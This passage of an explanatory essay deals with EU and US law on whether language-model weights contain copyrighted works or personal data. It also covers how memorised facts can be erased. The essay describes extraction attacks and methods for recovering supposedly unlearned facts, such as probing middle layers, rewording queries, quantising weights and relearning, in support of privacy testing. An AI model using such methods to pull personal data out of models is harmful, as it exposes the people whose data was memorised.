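The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is about a news story. A Hungarian website reported in 2023 that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and critics' worries, neither of which was in the article. The website's owner, Like Company, sued Google under a separate right that EU law gives to press publishers.

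Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026, and the press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises it. In his view, the publishers' right covers an article's form of expression but not the facts it reports, because publishers should not have a monopoly on the news. A chatbot may therefore tell users about Kozsó's plan. Its provider could infringe the right if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that users no longer need to read the original. Szpunar doubted that the answer about the dolphins met this test.

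The dispute offers little evidence about what Gemini's weights hold, because Gemini can retrieve articles from the web while it answers. The Hungarian court had also asked about training, but Szpunar advised the Court of Justice not to answer those questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the right covers the "online use" of a press publication, which he does not consider training to be.

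*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses training anyway, and concludes that the exception for text and data mining generally allows it. This is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's statement that the exception may not apply at all if developers can't prevent memorisation. The opinion also discusses "the trained model in itself", as part of an argument that training on protected works involves reproducing them. But Szpunar warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases.

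His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when he delivered it. If they follow his advice on the training questions, they won't decide whether a model can be a copy. A post on Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted that the court could probably avoid that question.

### Copies and derivative works in the United States

Plaintiffs in some of the early American lawsuits claimed that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. Lemley and Cooper report that courts have generally rejected this claim, including in *Andersen v. Stability AI* (2023) and *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). If the claim were correct, a model would infringe the copyright in every book it was trained on, even books from which it could not reproduce a sentence.

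American courts have yet to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work that it has memorised. The Munich court applied American law to Suno's training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence, but left open whether the weights are copies under that law. In *Andersen*, the judge has moved the hearing on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial, to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

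Lemley and Cooper find little guidance in the statute or earlier cases. They expect American courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where the work is easy to extract from the model. They think this result is unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley has represented the defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Andersen* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

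On their test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book, since it could generate nearly all of it. *The Da Vinci Code* is a less clear case, because many of the passages the model seems to have memorised are too improbable for anyone to generate in practice. Those passages would not count as copies under a test of straightforward extraction, but they might in Munich, where a copy can exist even if perceiving it requires full access to the parameters. However, detecting them requires the book's text, so even an expert probably could not perceive them from the weights alone.

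## Personal data in a model, and whether it can be erased

Anyone can repeat where Velinga was born without infringing copyright, but data protection law covers the fact itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), any information about a person is personal data if someone could work out who that person is. If Velinga were real, her birthplace would be personal data however a text worded it, even if she had published it herself. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data, called a controller, needs a legal basis for using it. It must also keep the data accurate, and people can ask it to correct or erase what it holds about them. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which nobody can link to a person by any of the "means reasonably likely to be used".

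If a model's weights contain personal data, a company that stores a copy of the model on its server may have duties towards everyone whose data is in it. If the weights don't, people can object to a chatbot's replies about them but not to the model itself. European regulators at first disagreed about whether weights contain personal data.

### Hamburg's argument from tokens

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. A typical model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anyone. Training makes "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would form *Mühe*, the German word for effort. HmbBfDI regards such relationships as patterns of language, without the targeted link to a person that the EU's Court of Justice had found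 in IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Denmark's authority had already compared models to statistical reports, which draw general conclusions from personal data without containing it.

By this argument, a text file with Mia Müller's address would hold no personal data either, because its characters also refer to nobody on their own. The information about her lies in how they are arranged. Models also store more than which syllable tends to follow which. In the experiments on recall, GPT-J had retrieved facts about a subject by the time it had processed the subject's name. HmbBfDI is right that nobody can reconstruct a whole training set from a model, whereas a key restores the whole of an encrypted text, but someone looking for one birthplace doesn't need the whole training set.

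HmbBfDI also had to explain why researchers could extract training data about real people. It said that an output may match the training data by chance, and that checking this requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. It added that the Court of Justice counts only means of identification that are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort. Extraction attacks require expertise and might break German law. One research team had spent only about 200 dollars on queries, but HmbBfDI pointed out that this figure excluded the researchers' time and the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

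These points are somewhat persuasive for obscure people, but no attack is needed when a model answers a plain question correctly. IAPP's *Do LLMs store personal data?* gives the example "Who is the King of The Netherlands?" and argues that the GDPR's definitions concern what information does, not its technical form. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that exact recall of facts is a feature of these models rather than a fault. A correct reply still doesn't prove that the fact came from the weights. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* points out that a name in a reply may come from the prompt or a web search, or appear by chance.

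In HmbBfDI's view, people could ask for access, correction or erasure only for a system's inputs and outputs. A company could also use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully, because the violation would not extend to the weights.

### The European test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, declined to give one answer for all models. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, much as the Munich court later held that lyrics stored as probabilities can be copies. A model built to provide personal data from its training, such as one that imitates somebody's voice, is never anonymous. Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both of these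 are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains it through queries, whether deliberately or by accident.

The likelihood depends on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology and who can access the model. Under the earlier definition of usable information, what a model contains depends on which decoders are allowed. The GDPR in effect counts every decoder that people are reasonably likely to use, so the set grows as techniques become cheaper. If anyone can download the weights, the set might include probes, or a program that scores every city in Europe as a possible birthplace for Velinga. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only a few employees can use.

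The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant". If a model were trained on data about 100 million people, and each had only a one-in-a-million chance of having their address extracted, about 100 people would still have their addresses extracted. The risk also varies between people, because models memorise repeated text more easily. A low average extraction rate therefore can't show that the risk is insignificant for every person.

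To show that a model is anonymous, a developer has to document how it chose and filtered the training data, what it did during training to protect privacy, and how the model withstood attacks. The EDPB lists tests for reproduced training text, membership inference and the reconstruction of training data, among others. It warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to that kind of attack. Developers should also report the ratio of training data to parameters. This ratio is a weak guide to how much of a particular text a model has memorised, since Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of one Harry Potter book and very little of most other books. If the documents don't support the claim of anonymity, a regulator can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

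HmbBfDI has since accepted this approach. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, says the opinion replaces the authority's 2024 theses, although it still concentrates on safeguards in the complete AI system. Pesch (2025), citing two unnamed sources, reports that HmbBfDI expressly gave up its earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. In May 2025, HmbBfDI told Facebook and Instagram users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* that models incorporate training data "irrevocably" and that nobody can yet remove its influence. That statement is compatible with the 2024 theses, because a post can influence the weights without being recoverable from them.

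In July 2025, France's regulator, CNIL, published recommendations that turn the EDPB's test into a procedure (CNIL, 2025). CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) lists warning signs, including exact names and dates, duplicated or unusual records, and a large number of parameters relative to the data. CNIL advises developers that train a language model on unmodified web text to test it with attacks, starting with the easiest. In one example, a hospital trains a model first on public text and then on patients' reports with the names replaced. Simple queries to the model extract personal data that was in the public text. The hospital can either assume that the patients' data is just as exposed or run harder tests to find out.

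CNIL also says that using a system built on a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside the GDPR if users can't access the model and tests show that they are very unlikely to extract personal data. The GDPR could then apply to the weights on the developer's server but not to a customer's use of the product. If someone later finds a way to extract data, the provider may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

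### Whose means count

A fact can be personal data for one organisation and not for another. The Court of Justice of the EU considered this in September 2025 in a case about the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The agency had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte without revealing who wrote them. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press release on the ruling, explains that opinions are necessarily linked to the people who hold them. But if a recipient can't identify those people, the comments may not be personal data for that recipient. The agency still had to tell people about the transfer, because the court judged that duty from the agency's position when it collected the comments.

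The ruling was about comments in files, so it is uncertain how it applies to models. Suppose a developer replaces Velinga's name with a code before training and keeps the list of codes. What the model holds about her might then be personal data for the developer but not for a customer who can't link the code to her. This would not help a developer whose model answers questions about Velinga by name, because the question already identifies her. Codes can also fail to hide an identity. GPT-3.5 identified City 50337 as Paris from scattered distances, and a model might similarly identify a coded cellist from her teachers, prizes and concert dates.

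In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes the proposal as an "entity-relative" test, under which whether data counts as personal would depend on who holds it. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor criticised the proposal in February 2026, according to Kaufmann, writing for the law firm Osborne Clarke. IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal* reports that a draft by the member states dropped the change the same month.

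The member states settled their negotiating position in October and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for data with concealed identities, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The final text still had to be negotiated, so the package had not yet changed the law. The Austrian privacy group noyb objects to other parts of the position, and says in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that the position creates "massive loopholes" for AI.

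Under California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that are capable of outputting it. Because this test depends on what a system can output, nobody needs to decide whether tokens or weights refer to people. The law leaves open how to treat a system whose filter blocks personal information that the model would otherwise give. California's privacy law also exempts much publicly available information, so it might not protect a birthplace that Velinga had given in interviews, whereas the GDPR would.

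### False facts about real people

In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority about ChatGPT. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT who he was. The reply falsely stated that he had murdered two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In an earlier complaint about a public figure's date of birth, noyb said that OpenAI had offered to block the wrong date but could not correct it.

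A single reply can't show whether the model held the false story. A tester could ask about the man many times, in different words and with web search switched off, and ask the same questions about other people from his town. If only his name produced an accusation, and always of the same crime, the model's weights would probably connect his name to that crime, perhaps because training had confused him with somebody else. If the crime changed from one reply to the next, the model was probably making up stories about a name it had barely learned, and its weights would hold a tendency to invent rather than a particular false fact.

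The GDPR can apply in both cases. The EDPB's opinion covers personal data that a model gets wrong through statistical inference, and CNIL mentions false accusations of crime as a reason to act on a request. In 2024 HmbBfDI also accepted that people could ask for false outputs to be corrected, but held that the GDPR's accuracy principle did not apply to the model.

Correcting a stored error means weakening the false link in every wording and language without damaging true facts about the man. If the model is instead inventing the story, there is no particular record to delete. Removing what little it holds about him might make it decline to answer, as Claude did about the unknown "Michael Batkin", or might lead to a different invention. To correct the answer, the developer may have to train the model on more information about him, which is the opposite of what erasure requires.

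According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story after it began to search the web. noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model. The new replies can't show whether it is, because a search result can override what the weights would produce.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

A model can also produce true personal information that no document contains, for example by inferring Velinga's birthplace from Italo Svevo's. The EDPB's test can cover such facts, because it depends on whether people can obtain personal data from the model, and the EDPB's opinion mentions inference as well as reproduction.

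Inference can reveal more sensitive facts than a birthplace. CNIL describes a model trained on patients' locations, medical histories and habits to predict lung cancer. Few patients come from certain areas, so the model may have learned individual cases from those areas. An attacker who knows somebody's details could use the predicted risk to work out whether that person has cancer, although the model never outputs a diagnosis. CNIL considers these rare cases reason enough to test the model by attacking it.

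Deleting a person's data from a model's weights would not prevent the model from inferring facts about that person from text in its prompt. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments that people had posted on Reddit and asked for details such as the writers' location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. It could draw its conclusions from the comments and general knowledge about how people write. To prevent such guesses, the organisation that runs the system would have to restrict what users can ask it to infer.

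### Four ways to answer a request

If Velinga asks a developer to erase her birthplace from a model, the developer first has to find out whether the model holds it. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) accepts that nobody can yet identify everything a model has memorised about a person. It suggests that the developer ask her for prompts that reveal the data, or give the model part of a published biography to complete. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, the developer should tell her so.

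A developer that does find the birthplace has four main options:

- **Filtering** blocks the birthplace in the system's replies and leaves the weights as they are.
- **Editing** changes selected weights so that the model gives another answer, or none.
- **Unlearning** trains the model further to make it lose the information.
- **Retraining** builds a new model from data that leaves the information out.

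CNIL considers retraining the most effective way to remove personal data from a model. Developers can collect requests and deal with them together the next time they train a model. They normally have one month to respond to a request and can take two more months in complex cases. When retraining would be disproportionate, CNIL accepts a filter if the developer shows that users can't bypass it.

CNIL prefers filters that remove personal data in general over a blacklist of people who have complained, because unusual replies about those people could reveal who they are. Hamburg's public administration uses a blacklist in LLMoin, its AI writing assistant, to handle objections and requests for correction or erasure. HmbBfDI considered LLMoin's safeguards sufficient for internal use by a limited group. A blacklist would give much less protection if anyone could download the weights.

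People don't always have a right to erasure. CNIL gives the example of a public figure who asks to be removed from a language model that correctly describes public figures' roles. The developer can in principle refuse because retraining costs so much. In another example, a model used by insurers reveals how somebody's claim was settled, and the developer has to offer a solution. A famous cellist's birthplace seems closer to the public figure's case.

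Unlearning methods differ, but a simple one adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity:

loss = −L(forget) + λ L(retain)

L(forget) is the model's average loss on the texts it should forget, and L(retain) is its average loss on other texts. A high loss means that the model assigns a text low probability, so the minus sign makes training lower the probability of the unwanted text. The second term helps preserve the model's predictions on the other texts, and λ sets the balance between the two. If training lowers the probability of "Trieste" after "Velinga was born in" from 0.9 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises from about 0.1 to 6.9. This counts as success under the method, but the later layers could have learned to suppress "Trieste" after the earlier ones retrieved it, which would leave the link between Velinga and the city in the weights.

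### Whether the information is gone

In 2023 Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether editing a model removes facts or hides them. They used ROME and similar methods to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them. They read the model's middle layers, where traces of a deleted answer sometimes remained, and they reworded the question, because an edit made for one wording did not always work for others. They counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer appeared in a short list of candidates. The attacks recovered up to 38 per cent of the facts. Defences designed for particular attacks lowered the rate, but none worked against all of them.

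A short list can also contain the right answer by luck. Someone guessing several birthplaces for a cellist called Velinga might include Trieste. The strongest evidence therefore comes from comparing the recovery rate with the rate for a model that never held the fact.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in 2024 that makes guessing less of a problem. They used unlearning methods on a large set of facts, trained the model again on some of those facts, and then tested it on the others. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another. For example, learning that one person was born in Graz says nothing about where Velinga was born. If the model gives the right answer for Velinga after training on other people's birthplaces, it must have kept the answer. The measure is:

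recovery = accuracy after further training / accuracy before unlearning

For information that the models had learned in their original training, recovery reached 88 per cent. If a model answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly before unlearning and 30 per cent afterwards, a recovery of 88 per cent would mean that further training brought it back to about 70 per cent. If each question had four options, guessing would give 25 per cent, or a recovery of 31 per cent. The result is far above that, so most of the information must have stayed in the weights.

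Deeb and Roger also found that unlearning looked more effective for facts the models learned in a separate, later round of training. Many studies use such facts because researchers can invent them and control how often the model sees them. A developer that tests its method on invented cellists could therefore overestimate how well it will work on Velinga, whose birthplace the model learned during its original training.

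Suppressed information can also come back without an attack. Companies often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities left an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. This is probably because these methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding cancels many of the changes. Someone could restore Velinga's birthplace this way without knowing that a developer had tried to erase it.

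Testing a model only by asking it where Velinga was born can also miss an old answer that the model no longer gives but still accepts. Davidson and colleagues' models still accepted old answers that they had stopped giving.

Some newer methods do more than suppress an answer. In 2025 Bruce Lee, Addie Foote and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. They first applied unlearning to a model so that its outputs no longer showed the unwanted ability. Then they damaged a copy of its weights with random noise and trained the copy to imitate those outputs. The copy recovered its general abilities but had little opportunity to relearn the unwanted one. In some tests it resisted relearning that ability under further training about as well as a model retrained on filtered data, and it took 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power that retraining needed. The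 method works only if the imitated outputs lack the information, because a copy trained on outputs that still contained clues to Velinga's birthplace could learn it from them.

### Models that never saw the fact

An unlearned model is most fairly compared with one that never trained on the information. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues built a test called TOFU around this comparison. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. They then tried to remove information about some of the authors with unlearning methods, and compared the results with models that had never trained on that information. None of the basic methods they tried produced a good match.

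The comparison can detect both incomplete erasure and overcorrection. A model that still gives "Trieste" a higher probability than the comparison model does has probably kept some of the information. But a much lower probability for "Trieste" than for any other Italian city also reveals the answer, because a model trained without information about Velinga would not single that city out. After successful erasure, "Trieste" should be about as likely for Velinga as for an unknown cellist with a similar name.

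Developers can also leave information out from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text about dangerous biology. The models did poorly on questions about that subject but kept their other abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, far more than models treated with existing methods after training. This attack tried to teach the models the missing information, whereas Deeb and Roger tried to bring out information that was already there. Resistance to such teaching is even stronger evidence that the information is absent, though enough training could presumably teach it to the model.

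O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use information filtered out of their training data when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with a search tool could find Velinga's birthplace online. Unlike a filter for a whole subject, which can be broad, a filter for one person also has to recognise her under other names and spellings, and distinguish her from other people called Velinga. Hints such as the comparison with Svevo may still get through the filter. A developer could avoid much of this by anonymising all the training text, as in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, but few companies would want a general chatbot that knows so little.

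### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could first ask what the developer is claiming. If the developer claims that users can't get the birthplace from its chatbot, the regulator should test the chatbot, including its search tool. If the developer claims that the weights no longer hold the birthplace, the regulator has to test the weights directly, with the filters and search switched off.

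For the second claim, testers could reword the questions, ask for step-by-step reasoning, and ask the model to choose between Trieste and other cities. They could also read the middle layers and round the weights. The most informative test would be a version of Deeb and Roger's. Suppose a developer has erased the birthplaces of 400 people. An independent tester could train a copy of the model on 100 of them and ask about the other 300. The tester would also ask about people whose birthplaces had never been in the training data, to measure how often the model guesses correctly.

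Even if the tester recovers none of the 300 birthplaces, the true recovery rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n when n independent attempts all fail. The result is also an average for the group, while the EDPB's test applies to every person, so someone whose birthplace appears on thousands of websites would need a separate test.

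General statements about how models work are weaker evidence than tests on the model in question. HmbBfDI's annual report describes a system that the Hamburg police use to analyse video from public squares. The institute that trains it told HmbBfDI that the model stores only abstract parameters, and that Hamburg's footage makes up too little of the training data for anyone to reconstruct it. A small share doesn't rule out reconstruction, since CNIL warns that models tend to memorise rare and unusual records first. Only tests on the trained model could show whether it has memorised any of the footage.

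A method called differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks a tester has thought of. It adds noise during training so that one record can have only a small effect on the result:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

With ε at 0.1 and δ close to zero, including the record can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. Both the EDPB and CNIL recommend such techniques. The guarantee weakens when several records contain the same fact. If twenty pages give Velinga's birthplace and the method protects each page separately, their combined ε can be as high as 2, and including them all could make a result more than seven times as likely. The noise can also make the model less capable, and a developer can't add the guarantee to a model it has already trained.

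Demanding all this for every request would be unreasonable. The insurance settlement in CNIL's example, or a false accusation of murder, would justify much more work than a birthplace printed in concert programmes. For the birthplace, a regulator might accept a well-tested filter until the developer next trains a model. CNIL recommends that developers explain how they interpreted a request and what they did about it. A developer that has only installed a filter should therefore tell Velinga that it has blocked her birthplace, not erased it.
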